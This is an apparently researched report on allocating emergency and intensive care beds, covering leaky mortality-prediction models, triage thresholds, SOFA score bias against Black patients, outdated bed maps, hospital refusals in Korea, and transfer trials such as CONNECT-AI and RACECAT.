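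XGBoost's overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 82.6% of the patients went home. A program that predicted discharge for everyone would have been right that often without identifying a single death. On the study's measure of how well a model identifies deaths, XGBoost scored only 67%, while a neural network scored 83% despite a lower overall accuracy of 83.4%. The neural network would be better for a regulating doctor who is worried about missing a dying patient.

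A more basic problem is that the models used information from the future. Their ten inputs were:

- known when the doctor requests a bed: age, sex, diagnosis, SOFA band, EUP and the type of bed requested
- unknown at that point: the hospital that takes the patient, the type of bed they first occupy, the type of bed they leave from and the length of their stay

The type of bed a patient leaves from nearly reveals whether they survived, because patients who recover usually move to a ward before going home. Of the patients whose last bed was in intensive care, 48% died, compared with 7% of those who were last in a ward. The final bed type was the most important input in all but one of the seven models. *Artificial intelligence applied to analyzes during the pandemic* (Barreto, Veras and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of COVID-19 patients in the same state, also used the length of stay and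 the final type of bed.

So the 88% does not measure how well such a model would work when a regulating doctor has to decide. The accuracy would probably be lower with only the six inputs available by then. Barreto and colleagues have published their dataset, so this would be easy to check.

Even a perfect prediction of death would not show who should get the bed. The records describe what happened to patients after admission, so they include nobody who died in the queue. A model trained on them can learn that 40% of patients like Bruno die in intensive care, but not that 80% would die without it. A regulating doctor who used the prediction to favour likely survivors would choose Ana, and one who favoured those most likely to die would choose Carla.

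Past decisions can also distort the predictions. During the pandemic, patients with a high EUP went mainly to palliative care beds. Some may have died because they received less intensive treatment, but a model trained on their records would only associate high scores with death. If doctors then relied on the model to withhold intensive care from similar patients, those patients' deaths would seem to confirm its predictions.

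### Where to set the threshold

A model that estimates risk flags a patient as critical when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of critical patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-critical patients it does not flag. Lowering the threshold catches more critical patients but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose a coordination centre receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 are critical and 950 are not. Here are two possible settings:

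| Sensitivity and specificity | Critical patients flagged | Critical patients missed | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 140 |
| 98% and 80% | 49 | 1 | 190 | 239 |

The lower threshold identifies four more critical patients but produces 95 more false alarms, or about 24 for each extra patient found. That may well be worthwhile if a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a doctor's time. At five minutes each, reviewing the flagged requests would take about 20 hours instead of just under 12. At the 4,500 requests a day that Minas Gerais reported, the centre would have to review about 1,075 flagged requests a day instead of 630.

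False alarms do more harm when a flag moves a patient up the queue without further review. At the lower threshold, only about one in five flagged patients is critical, so over-triaging the other four can delay a bed for the critical patient. The lower threshold is safer only if someone has time to review the flagged patients.

The results also depend on how common critical illness is. In a bad week with 100 critical patients per 1,000 requests, the same software at the 90% and 90% setting would give 90 correct flags and 90 false alarms, so half the flags would be right instead of a third.

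A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. For example, the rate at which GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics about the most urgent ambulance request does not measure how much harm the disagreements would have caused. The rate also assumes that the paramedics were correct, so a patient whom both the model and the paramedics under-triaged would count as a success.

### SOFA and Black patients

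During the pandemic, many US states planned to ration intensive care with rules that, like the EUP, favoured patients with low SOFA scores. These rules are fair only if the same score means the same chance of survival for everyone. Several research groups have tested whether this is true for Black patients.

In the largest of these studies, *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (2021), Miller, Han and colleagues applied three published rationing rules to the records of 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same SOFA score. One of the rules, from Pennsylvania, gave top priority to patients with scores below 6. In that group, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients.

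Miller and colleagues then found that raising the cut-off for Black patients by two points gave the two groups the same adjusted risk of death. By this measure, in a shortage so severe that only the top group got care, the Pennsylvania rule would have wrongly excluded Black patients in 2,601 of 16,688 stays, or 15.6%. In a mild shortage, it would have wrongly excluded them in only 379 stays, but those would have been more than half of all the Black patients' stays it excluded.

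Creatinine, a waste product in the blood that is used in SOFA to score kidney function, may be part of the explanation. Black patients in the US have higher average levels than White patients whose kidneys work equally well, so they can get more points. The platelet score underestimated Black patients' risk relative to White patients', as Black patients died more often than White patients with the same score. The gap in overall risk shrank but did not disappear when the researchers adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis. The researchers used measurements from up to 24 hours after admission, which a doctor rationing beds would not have had.

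Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, studied scores that six Boston-area hospitals gave their intensive care patients during a real surge in April and May 2020. The hospitals calculated the scores in case they ran out of beds or ventilators, but never had to use the scores. The system converted SOFA to points with the same cut-offs as the EUP. Of the 79 Black patients, 12 (15.2%) fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 other patients (8.1%).

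The numbers are small, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The finding also raises a different issue from Miller's. Black patients could fall into the lowest-priority group more often because the score overestimates their risk, or because they are sicker when they reach intensive care. Better calibration would fix only the overestimate. If they are sicker, even a perfectly accurate score would still place them in that group more often.

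Two other studies of COVID-19 patients, both from the Yale New Haven health system in Connecticut, help distinguish between these explanations. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients were more likely than White patients to have a SOFA score of 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found the same pattern, but no significant difference in deaths or intensive care admissions. This suggests that SOFA overestimated the risk for Black patients. However, Miller and colleagues cite a study that found no racial disparity in priority groups, though it did not compare survival within those groups.

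More recent evidence suggests that SOFA was a poor guide for almost everyone. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) studied 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 hospitals in the US Midwest between 2020 and 2022. They measured how often the score ranked a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived. In the hospitals used for validation, the figure was 54%, when chance alone would give 50%. Grouping the scores into three priority bands, as New York's rules do, lowered it to 51%.

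Much of the problem was that SOFA doesn't include age. It predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but only 5% did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, and 31% died. Adding age improved the ranking to 62%, which is still not good, and narrowed the racial gaps without closing them. In the validation hospitals, 12.0% of Black patients died, while SOFA alone predicted 13.6% and SOFA with age predicted 13.4%. For Hispanic patients, adding age lowered the prediction from 13.2% to 11.9%, but only 8.9% died.

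Health services that want better predictions must therefore decide whether to use age, even though the Pernambuco specialists objected to it and many US states removed it from their rules on civil rights grounds.

These results may not apply to Brazil, where the population is different and the simplified SOFA uses different measurements for the lungs and liver, though it still uses creatinine. The 24 fields that Barreto and colleagues extracted from RegulaRN did not include race, so their dataset cannot show whether the EUP has the same problem.

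### Missing and outdated values

Hospitals often lack some of the measurements that a score requires, so the software needs a rule for missing values. Both Miller and Hermsen scored unmeasured components as 0, meaning normal. Hermsen and colleagues also filled later gaps with the patient's last known value. A Brazilian COVID-19 form from March 2021, *CLASSIFICACAO DE GRAVIDADE COVID 19 SEM PONTUACAO* (2021), required staff to count any missing item as 1 point.

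Counting a missing test as normal moves a patient up the queue if low scores go first, but down if high scores go first, as they seem to in Core-MG. In the latter case, a small hospital without a laboratory would under-triage its patients because it could not test them.

The EUP allows doctors to replace some missing tests with what they can see, since emergency departments often have no laboratory results. But the replacements do not always give the same score as the tests. If the software applies the table literally, a patient gets 0 points for the kidneys based on normal creatinine but 1 based on normal urine output. For a patient with 5 points from the other organs, that difference raises the converted SOFA from 1 to 2 and moves the patient back in the queue. A patient with visibly yellow skin gets the full 4 points for the liver, although a clotting test might have given 2.

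Some of the points also reflect the treatment a patient is getting. Simplified SOFA gives 3 or 4 points for the lungs only to patients on a ventilator. Someone who needs a ventilator in a hospital that has none will score as healthier than someone who is already on one.

Even a complete score can go out of date. Under the old system in Minas Gerais, updates could be 12 hours apart. Suppose a woman with a blood infection has a SOFA score of 3 at 8 a.m. By 2 p.m. her blood pressure has collapsed and her score is 8, but her doctor does not update the request until 8 p.m. In a queue that puts the sickest first, she spends six hours behind patients who are less ill. Bezerra, Mello and colleagues called for constant re-evaluation for this reason and because the supply of beds keeps changing.

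More frequent updates have a perverse effect under the EUP. If the kidneys of the man with pneumonia get slightly worse, his SOFA total rises from 9 to 10 and his EUP score from 5 to 6, so his doctor's honest update lowers his priority for a bed. This follows from ranking patients by prognosis, but it gives doctors a reason to delay reporting bad news, and families may find it hard to accept.

A patient's SOFA score can rise from 0 to 5 without changing the EUP, because every score in that range gets one point. In Barreto's data, 78% of patients were in this lowest SOFA band, so for most of the queue the EUP's SOFA points did not distinguish between levels of organ dysfunction. The second half of the EUP separates some of these patients, but it measures chronic disease and frailty, which hardly change from one hour to the next.

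Software could recalculate the score whenever a new test result arrives. Hermsen and colleagues did this hourly with past records, using the worst value for each organ over the previous 48 hours. This prevents one missing or unusually good reading from hiding a serious problem, but a patient who recovers quickly keeps a bad score for up to two days.

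## Availability: whether the bed, team and specialist are really free

A place is available only if a bed and the staff, equipment and specialist the patient needs are all free when the patient arrives. Hospitals and bed maps often count physical beds instead, meaning any bed in the building, or licensed beds, meaning those the authorities allow the hospital to run. A bed shown as free was empty when somebody last updated the map, but it may have been filled since.

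A single number on a map cannot show which patients a hospital can take. Suppose a hospital has 20 intensive care beds and a licence for 18. Tonight it has enough nurses for 15 patients and is treating 14. It has six empty beds and its licence allows four more patients, but its nurses can care for only one more. If the only neurosurgeon is operating until midnight, the hospital can take a man with pneumonia but not a woman with a brain haemorrhage.

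Each additional resource a patient needs lowers the chance that everything is free at once. If the bed, the nurse, the ventilator and the specialist are each free 90% of the time, independently of one another, all four are free only 66% of the time. In practice, shortages tend to coincide on busy nights, so all four would be free somewhat more than 66% of the time on average, but less often on those nights.

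### How quickly a bed map goes out of date

Suppose, for illustration, that a free intensive care bed is filled after four hours on average, with the same chance of being filled in each hour it remains free. The probability that a bed shown as free is still free t hours after the last update is then e^(−t/4). If the map is refreshed every eight hours, as Core-MG's is, this probability averages 43% between refreshes and falls to 14% just before the next one.

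The patient also has to get there. The last column of this table adds an hour's journey:

| Map refreshed every | Still free when the crew look (average) | Still free just before the refresh | Still free on arrival an hour later (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 43% | 14% | 34% |
| 1 hour | 88% | 78% | 69% |
| 15 minutes | 97% | 94% | 75% |
| Continuously | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Most of the gain comes from moving to hourly updates. After that, the patient's travel time matters more than how current the display is. Even a perfect live display would send about one patient in five to a bed that someone else had taken during the journey, and only reserving the bed prevents this.

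The 43% depends heavily on the four-hour figure. In a bad week, free beds might last only an hour on average, and the 43% would drop to 12%. A map that updates slowly is therefore least reliable when hospitals are fullest. It also misses free beds, because one that empties just after a refresh stays hidden for almost eight hours while patients wait.

South Korean hospitals must periodically report the number of beds and patients in their emergency departments to a national system that displays the figures online in real time, according to *Development of a machine-learning algorithm to predict in-hospital cardiac arrest*, a study that used the country's emergency records. The displayed figures are therefore only as recent as each hospital's last report. In Gwangju, a city in the south-west, 21 emergency institutions were due to list their free beds on a local platform, according to Asia Business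 Daily's *Gwangju City to Fully Launch "One-Stop Emergency Medical Platform" in November*.

There seems to be no published audit, for either Korea or Core-MG, of how often a bed shown as free really was free. Korea does check other emergency data, but only about past patients. A committee audits the transfer records that paramedics file, and software filters errors out of the clinical records that hospitals send after a patient leaves.

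An audit of the bed map would be cheap. At each of 200 random moments, inspectors could phone a hospital that the map shows as having a free bed and ask whether it could take a particular kind of patient immediately. They could then estimate the map's accuracy to within about seven percentage points.

### Why specialists are harder to track than beds

Software can work out most of a hospital's bed count automatically because the records change when a patient is admitted or discharged. There is no similar automatic update when a surgeon swaps a shift, starts a six-hour operation or goes home ill.

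Even inside one hospital, staff often fail to reach the right doctor. *Getting the (Right) Doctor, Right Away* (Gupta and Khanna, 2016) describes a 57-year-old woman who was short of breath after hip surgery and whose heart then stopped. Her team revived her, and an X-ray showed a collapsed lung. The radiologist knew this was urgent but did not know whom to page, so she had to phone the recovery unit, find a nurse and have the nurse look up the rota. The patient recovered, but the delay could have killed her.

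Gupta and Khanna cite a study of two teaching hospitals in which 1,409 of 10,190 pages over two months, or 14%, went to the wrong doctor. About 15% of the misdirected pages were emergencies, which is three or four a day. HealthDay's *Pages to Doctors Don't Always Hit the Mark* identifies the hospitals as Sunnybrook and Toronto General, in Canada, and says the doctors who got these pages were off duty and out of the hospital. Of the misdirected pages, 36% were sent on the day after the doctor's on-call shift, 22% in the evening and 21% during scheduled teaching half-days, so roughly four in five came when someone else had probably taken over.

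The 14% figure comes from messages sent in 2008 about patients already on the wards, so it is not an estimate of how often an ambulance request reaches the wrong surgeon today. However, *Paging the Right Resident the First Time on General Internal Medicine* (Carson, Gottheil and colleagues, 2019) describes staff at another Canadian teaching hospital still reporting that nurses often paged the wrong junior doctors.

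The usual remedy is to contact a role rather than a person. At Gupta and Khanna's own hospital in San Francisco, every patient's record names a "first call" team with a fixed pager number. At each change of shift, the incoming doctor redirects that number to their own pager. If a patient has no first-call team, or has two, the software displays a warning. The hospital sends more than 1,000 messages a day this way and reports good feedback, but Gupta and Khanna don't give error rates from before and after the system was introduced. *Assigning a team-based pager for on-call physicians reduces paging errors* (Shieh, Chi and Kulik, 2014) reports that shared team pagers did reduce errors at a large academic hospital.

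An allocation system could use the same method to send a stroke request to "neurosurgeon on call". The message would reach the right person, but that person might be operating. The system needs data on both who is on call and whether they are free.

Registers of what hospitals can do change too slowly to show what is free at a given moment. Korea had 402 emergency departments in three levels in 2020, according to *Association between time to emergency neurosurgery and clinical outcomes*, a nationwide study of brain haemorrhages. The 163 departments in the top two levels "mostly" have neurosurgeons on call, and the 38 in the top level also have an emergency operating room. These levels are useful for deciding which hospital to ask, but they don't show whether its neurosurgeon or operating room is free on a given night. In Minas Gerais, a prosecutor complained that even the list of accredited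 procedures was inconsistent.

Korea has tried to collect this information directly. A platform launched in 2024 sends hospitals' data on four critical conditions to the national emergency system, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants, whose description uses material from a Korean government agency. The platform is supposed to display free beds, working equipment, capacity for major illnesses and which staff are available. These are the right things to display, but the description includes no evaluation and doesn't explain how the platform would be updated when a surgeon starts operating.

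### Why hospitals refuse patients

Korean hospitals notify the national system when they have difficulty accepting emergency patients. The number of notices rose from 58,520 in 2023 to 110,033 in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Leading Cause of Emergency Room Refusals Is "Staff Shortage"*. Staff shortages accounted for 32% of notices in 2023 (18,750) and 40% in 2024 (43,658).

| Reason given | Change, 2023 to 2024 | Notices, January–August 2025 | Share |
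|---|---|---|---|
| Staff shortage | +133% | 30,504 | 36.7% |
| Bed shortage | +24% | 7,462 | 9.0% |
| Equipment shortage | +33% | 1,062 | 1.3% |
| Other reasons | +96% | 43,985 | 52.9% |

Staff shortage is the most common specific reason, with about four times as many notices as bed shortage. The "Other reasons" category is larger, but it is mixed and includes problems with medical departments and enquiries before a transfer. Some of the department problems are probably also due to missing specialists. Staff shortage was also the main reason in the notices of restricted care from early 2026.

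The categories are also unreliable for identifying refusals caused by busy surgeons. Hospitals' notices citing an operation in progress fell by 86% in 2024. In the first eight months of 2025, the four reasons in the table cover all but 168 of the 83,181 notices. It is hard to believe that busy surgeons caused so few refusals in a whole country. Hospitals may now record those cases as staff shortages or "other". If so, software trained on these records would have trouble distinguishing a surgeon who will be free in an hour from one the hospital does not employ.

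The reasons for these notices also vary by region. Among the 20 hospitals that sent the most notices in 2024, those in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, cited a lack of beds in 91.2% of their notices. In Daegu, which had the most notices, the main reason was a lack of staff. A better bed map could therefore help a lot in Gyeonggi but would help much less in Daegu, where the SAVE-R trial is planned. SAVE-R does take account of specialist teams, so its success in Daegu will depend heavily on the quality of its information about them.

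A hospital with empty beds can have good reasons to report itself full. It may be keeping a bed for a patient who is still in surgery, or its nurses may already have too many patients. Lee Hyung-min, who heads an association of emergency doctors, gave the example of a patient with a brain haemorrhage and a hospital without a neurosurgeon. The patient needs an operation, he said, so it makes little sense to ask why the hospital did not provide first aid.

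Fear of prosecution also leads some doctors to refuse patients. Lee said doctors would have no reason to refuse if it were clear what should happen to patients next and the law protected doctors from liability. This implies that some refusals are not due to a lack of capacity. A crew looking at a screen cannot tell whether a hospital is refusing because it is full, because its doctors fear liability, or because it wants a lighter workload.

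The law passed on 1 October 2026 sets out the grounds on which a hospital may refuse patients, 서울신문 reported. Two days earlier, Lee's association objected that hospitals cannot objectively prove a shortage of staff or equipment in real time, or check and report every hour that they are unable to accept patients (조, 2026, *"수술이 필요한 환자에게 응급처치하라는 법이 맞나"*). The association has an interest in keeping the power to refuse, but its concern about the workload is reasonable. If all 402 departments reported by hand every hour and each report took two minutes, the reports would take over 320 hours of staff time a day nationwide.

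The association wanted the law to accept the on-site emergency specialist's judgement as a valid reason to refuse a patient, and Lee said lawmakers rejected this. That specialist usually knows best whether the hospital can cope. But if their judgement is always sufficient, nobody can find out which refusals were necessary. A compromise would be to accept the refusal immediately, record the reason, and check a sample against the operating schedule and staff rota the next day.

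### Predicting admissions

Many of the beds a hospital fills each night go to people who are already in the emergency department but not yet formally admitted. A model that predicts these admissions could give the hospital hours more notice, leaving it time to discharge patients, call in nurses or tell ambulance crews to expect a shortage.

Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, a press release from a New York hospital group, describes one of the larger tests of predicting admissions. The researchers trained a model on more than a million past visits and compared its predictions with those of over 500 nurses for nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals over two months. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy. The study did not measure whether the predictions shortened boarding, the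 time admitted patients wait in the emergency department for a free bed. The group planned to test that next.

Good predictions for individual patients can still mislead a hospital that uses their total to decide how many ambulances to accept. Suppose 20 patients are waiting, each with a 40% chance of admission, and the hospital has ten usable beds. The expected number of admissions is eight, which seems to leave two beds. If the hospital promises both to ambulance patients, there is about a 40% chance that more than eight of the 20 will need admission and it will run short. If it keeps all ten beds for the waiting patients, it will have enough for them 87% of the time, but it will turn both ambulances away and usually have empty beds afterwards.

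No model can remove that trade-off, and the hospital has to decide which error is worse. The map should therefore show predicted admissions separately from occupied beds. If a hospital reports ten empty beds as "full" because it expects patients to fill them, a regulating doctor looking for a bed for a dying patient cannot see that any are empty, and so cannot argue for one.

### Holding and confirming a place

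A reservation would deal with both the stale map and the journey. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. **Time-stamped status.** The hospital reports its beds, nurses, equipment and specialists separately, each with the time of the last check. The crew or regulating doctor can then distinguish a bed checked five minutes ago from one checked at breakfast.
2. **Temporary hold.** When the system sends a request, it marks the place as held for that patient for a few minutes. Others see that it is held, so two centres working from the same record cannot both claim it.
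3. **Confirmation.** The receiving team confirms that it can treat this patient at the expected time of arrival. For a brain haemorrhage, that means an answer from the neurosurgeon as well as the emergency doctor.
4. **Expiry.** If nobody confirms in time, the hold ends and the request moves to another hospital. A confirmed reservation also has an end time, a little after the expected arrival.
5. **Release.** The place becomes free again if the patient dies, improves or goes elsewhere. If the hospital loses the place, for example because a patient with a ruptured artery walks in and needs the same surgeon, it must tell the crew at once.

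A hospital should find a free operating room and surgeon before it accepts a patient. In the Seoul demonstration of software that writes transfer requests, Seoul National University Hospital accepted the stroke patient before its system looked for a free neurosurgery operating room, according to Asia Business Daily. A staged scenario always has a free room, but on a real night there may not be one.

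Confirmation takes time, but usually less than a wasted journey. Suppose an unsuitable first hospital delays the patient by 40 minutes, and confirmation takes four, about as long as each refusal took in Busan. Going without confirmation would lose 23 minutes on average if the map is right 43% of the time, but only two if it is right 95% of the time, when waiting for an answer would take longer than it saves. Confirmation saves time on average only if the map is right less than 90% of the time. Crews can reduce the delay by setting off while they wait, if the likely hospitals are in the same direction.

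Holds also take beds away from other patients. If each of the six hospitals that SAVE-R contacts held a bed for ten minutes, every patient would block five beds they would never use. At 12 requests an hour, about ten beds would stand empty at any moment. It would be better to ask all six but hold a bed only at the hospital that gets the patient, or to release the other five as soon as one confirms.

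A busy department may not answer at all. Blum (1992) found that 10% of pages to hospital interns conveyed nothing, because the intern did not answer or the person who paged them did not pick up the return call. Asking six hospitals at once also gives each department more requests to answer, most of them for patients who will go elsewhere.

The deadline for departments to answer a request is a compromise. If they take three minutes on average, with some much slower than others, about 81% of answers would arrive within five minutes and about 96% within ten. But a ten-minute limit would double the wait for a patient whose request nobody has seen.

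The system needs a rule for when a hospital doesn't reply. If no reply counts as a refusal, a department can avoid patients by ignoring the screen, but if it counts as acceptance, the ambulance may arrive at a department where nobody has read the message. The safest rule is probably to pass the case to a person with the authority to phone the hospital, while the system tries other hospitals. In Korea, doctors at the central emergency centre could do this, since they are already on duty around the clock to help with transfers. If a hospital proves hard to find, the next step in the Daegu pilot is to request a transfer to another region, according to Park (2026), in *Preventing Emergency Room Transfer Delays*.

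Authorities can also choose a hospital without waiting for its agreement. From March to May 2026, a pilot in Gwangju and the two Jeolla provinces let regional situation rooms select the hospital for severe cases, according to Asia Business Daily's *When Severe Emergency Patients Occur*, published before it began. Officials judged the pilot a success, and Herald Business' *Zero ER rejections recorded over 3 months* reported no refusals. But if hospitals cannot refuse patients, the absence of refusals does not show that a surgeon was free. A more informative figure would be the share of patients whose first hospital gave them definitive treatment, meaning the treatment that resolves the emergency.

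## Suitability: choosing a hospital that can treat the patient

Suitability is how well the treatment a hospital can deliver in time matches what a patient will need. A hospital with a free bed and a full team can still be unsuitable for a particular patient.

Suppose a man is having a heart attack at 2 a.m. and needs a cardiologist to open a blocked artery through a catheter. The ambulance crew can choose between three invented hospitals:

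| Hospital | Drive | Delay after arrival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 8 min | 105 min (no catheter team, so he needs a transfer) | 113 min |
| Least crowded | 15 min | 45 min (the team comes in from home) | 60 min |
| Most capable | 30 min | 15 min (the team is on site) | 45 min |

The most capable hospital is the best choice at 2 a.m., but by 2 p.m. the least crowded hospital also has its team on site and could open the artery 30 minutes after the ambulance sets off. If the man has only strained a chest muscle, the nearest hospital is good enough, and taking him to the most capable one would use up a place there.

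An allocation system that ranks hospitals by distance or free beds would get some of these cases wrong even if its data were completely up to date. A better system has to predict what treatment the patient will need, usually before anyone has made a diagnosis, and then estimate how soon each hospital could start it. Outdated data about what each hospital can treat can make that estimate wrong, and may be why Core-MG reportedly sent patients to hospitals that could not treat them.

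### The CONNECT-AI study

The largest published test of such a system in ambulances seems to be CONNECT-AI, which Yonsei University researchers ran in 2021 in north-west Seoul and the neighbouring city of Goyang. *A Novel Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Digital Network for Prehospital Emergency Support* describes three AI services for the crews:

- guidance on first aid, based on standard protocols
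- a prediction of the treatment the patient would need in hospital, to help inexperienced crews recognise critical cases
- a ranked list of hospitals that could provide the predicted treatment, with a button for sending requests to several hospitals at once

Crews wore microphones, and a camera and defibrillator in the ambulance sent live video and vital signs to the emergency departments. A crew could drive to a listed hospital without phoning first, unless the hospital had signalled that it could not take the patient. If the crew needed a hospital marked unavailable, they sent a request and waited for it to accept.

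Each region had 16 weeks with the system and 16 weeks without it, in opposite orders. The researchers did not randomise patients or ambulances. They analysed 14,853 patients, of whom 2,226 travelled while the system was switched on. The primary outcome was the share of long transports, roughly the slowest quarter of journeys.

| Patients | Long transports without the system | Long transports with the system |
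|---|---|---|
| All patients | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Region 2 (Goyang) | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| Fever or respiratory symptoms | 36.5% | 30.1% |
| Fever or respiratory symptoms, sent to the recommended hospital | 36.5% | 24.8% |
| Hospital sent an acceptance signal (compared with all patients without the system) | 27.5% | 19.6% |

The primary outcome was worse with the system, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), although the paper's discussion describes it as no significant change. The difference was small in practice, with a median journey of ten minutes instead of nine. The spread of journey times suggests that a "long" transport began at about 13 minutes.

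The results are most encouraging for patients with fever or respiratory symptoms. During the pandemic, crews had to find them a hospital with a free isolation room, so a live list of hospitals could plausibly save a lot of searching. By contrast, 45% of all patients had mild conditions that most hospitals could treat. The published figures imply that long transports rose from about 26% to about 30% among patients without fever or respiratory symptoms.

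The result for acceptance signals is harder to interpret. A hospital that replies quickly is more likely to have room, so those patients would probably have had shorter journeys anyway. The comparison group includes patients whose nearest hospitals were full. Hospitals also sent few acceptance signals, which the researchers attributed partly to emergency doctors being too busy treating patients to reply.

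Transport time is a poor measure of suitability. It was counted from when the ambulance left the scene, so it excluded any time the crew spent at the scene phoning hospitals, which is the delay that simultaneous requests are supposed to reduce. A longer drive may also be the right choice, as it was for the man with the heart attack. The result that comes closest to measuring suitability is the share of patients whom the first emergency department transferred to another hospital, which was 2.2% with the system and 1.7% without it. The difference could be due to chance or to crews using the system for harder cases.

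### How often crews used it, and for whom

The paper gives usage rates of 29.0% in region 1 and 11.6% in region 2, but these figures divide the number of patients with the system by the number without it. They should be divided by the total. The text and the table of patient characteristics also swap the two regions:

| Patients with the system | Patients without it | Published rate | Share of all patients analysed | Region in the text | Region in the table |
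|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,269 | 4,376 | 29.0% | 22.5% | 1 | 2 |
| 957 | 8,251 | 11.6% | 10.4% | 2 | 1 |

The text is probably right, because the paper's description of the setting lists three fire stations in region 1, north-west Seoul, and the 1,269 patients came from an area with three stations. Across both regions, 15.0% of the patients analysed travelled with the system on. Even this is not quite a usage rate, because the researchers excluded patients if the crew decided that the system was inappropriate for them.

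The paper says that ambulances were "required" to use CONNECT-AI during the intervention weeks, but later says that crews were not obliged to. In practice they had a choice, and many found the extra microphone and screen a nuisance on top of the tablet they already carried. Crews used the system more for patients who were hard to place.

This choice undermines the study's most striking result. Among patients who went to the recommended hospital, 0.64% died in the emergency department, compared with 1.54% of patients without the system. The recommendation may not have caused this difference, because the two groups were different from the start. *A Novel Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Digital Network for Prehospital Emergency Support* reports that 2.49% of the patients without the system were unresponsive, compared with 1.45% of those with it. Crews may well have skipped the system for some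 of the sickest patients, since using it meant putting on a microphone while they were trying to resuscitate someone.

That gap could matter a great deal, since unresponsive patients are much more likely to die. If 40% of them died in the emergency department whether or not the crew used the system, the rest of the comparison group would have had a death rate of about 0.55%. Applying these two rates to the patients whose crews used the system gives an expected death rate of 1.1%, the same rate the researchers observed. Under this assumption, the system had no effect on deaths.

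The 0.64% figure also depends on which recommendations crews chose to follow. If crews took the sickest patients to the nearest hospital instead, the patients for whom they followed the recommendation would be healthier on average. Among all patients transported using the system, the fall in deaths from 1.5% to 1.1% was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The study also counted only deaths in the emergency department, so it missed patients who died later in intensive care.

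### Predicting unsuitable transfers

The CONNECT-AI team referred to a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues for its method of selecting hospitals. That study used machine learning on past records to predict inappropriate ambulance transfers of patients with suspected cardiovascular emergencies. A warning before departure could be very useful because the crew can still change the destination.

Such a model depends on how its developers define "inappropriate". One obvious definition, that the first hospital had to transfer the patient, would miss patients who died in the first emergency department before anyone could arrange a transfer, and patients who waited three hours there for an on-call surgeon. It would also label some transfers inappropriate when they were good care.

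A better definition would be whether the patient received definitive treatment within the time limit for their condition. This requires linking ambulance records to hospital records, which the CONNECT-AI researchers did for their study. It also requires doctors to agree on the time limits and on which hospital would have been best, but for some conditions they don't know the answers.

### Stroke: an uncertain destination

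For example, the woman with the stroke can get the clot-dissolving drug at her local hospital, but only a specialist centre can also remove the clot, a procedure called thrombectomy. If she goes to the local hospital first, she gets the drug sooner than if she goes straight to the specialist centre, but she gets the thrombectomy later because she needs a second journey.

Thrombectomy is mainly for patients with a blockage in a large brain artery, which the ambulance crew cannot see without a scan. The crew estimates the likelihood of a blockage from signs such as a weak arm or eyes that turn to one side. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, 2026) cites a Dutch study in which 12% of 1,039 patients with suspected stroke had such a blockage. In another Dutch study, ambulance checklists identified 38% to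 62% of the patients with a blockage and correctly ruled out 78% to 88% of the others.

Suppose a checklist has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%, and 120 of 1,000 patients with suspected stroke have a large blockage. The checklist would flag 72 of those 120 patients and 132 of the other 880. If crews took every flagged patient to the specialist centre, only about one in three would have the blockage.

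The RACECAT trial tested the two destinations in areas of Catalonia, Spain, where the nearest stroke centre could not perform thrombectomy. *Effect of Direct Transportation to Thrombectomy-Capable Center vs Local Stroke Center* (2022) reports on 1,401 patients whom crews suspected of having a large blockage. The researchers stopped recruiting early because an interim analysis showed the trial was very unlikely to find a benefit.

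| Outcome | Specialist centre first | Local centre first |
|---|---|---|
| Received the clot-dissolving drug* | 47.5% | 60.4% |
| Received thrombectomy* | 48.8% | 39.4% |
| Median disability after 90 days (0 = no symptoms, 6 = death)* | 3 | 3 |
| Died within 90 days, all patients | 27.3% | 27.2% |
| Died within 90 days, brain haemorrhage | 48.9% | 37.6% |

*Among the 949 patients whose stroke was due to a blocked artery.

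With direct transport, more patients had thrombectomy and fewer received the drug, with no overall difference in disability. But 302 of the patients had a brain haemorrhage, which neither clot treatment helps. The last row comes from *Effect of Bypassing the Closest Stroke Center in Patients with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2023), a preplanned analysis of these patients. Those who bypassed the local centre had significantly worse disability. The difference in deaths was large but fell just short of statistical significance. About 22% of patients on the longer journey had medical complications on the way, compared with about 6% of those who went to the local centre.

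A Danish trial, TRIAGE-STROKE, measured the trade-off more directly. *Transport Strategy in Patients With Suspected Acute Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke* (Behrndtz, Blauenfeldt and colleagues, 2023) reports that going straight to the specialist centre brought thrombectomy forward by 35 minutes but delayed the drug by 30. Patients who went directly seemed to do somewhat better, but the trial was far too small to be sure. It enrolled 171 of a planned 600 patients because two specialist centres withdrew, citing the burden of the extra direct admissions. A system that sends more patients to the most capable hospitals would put the same burden on those hospitals.

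Observational studies are more favourable to direct transport. *Latest evidence on transfer efficiency and patient outcomes* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 of them, with 10,059 patients. Those who went directly were more likely to be independent after 90 days, but they also had more brain bleeds and were no less likely to die. However, none of the studies was randomised, and the review covered only patients with strokes due to a blocked artery. It therefore left out people with haemorrhages, whom direct transport seems to have harmed in RACECAT. A crew that chooses a destination before the scan cannot tell which patients have haemorrhages.

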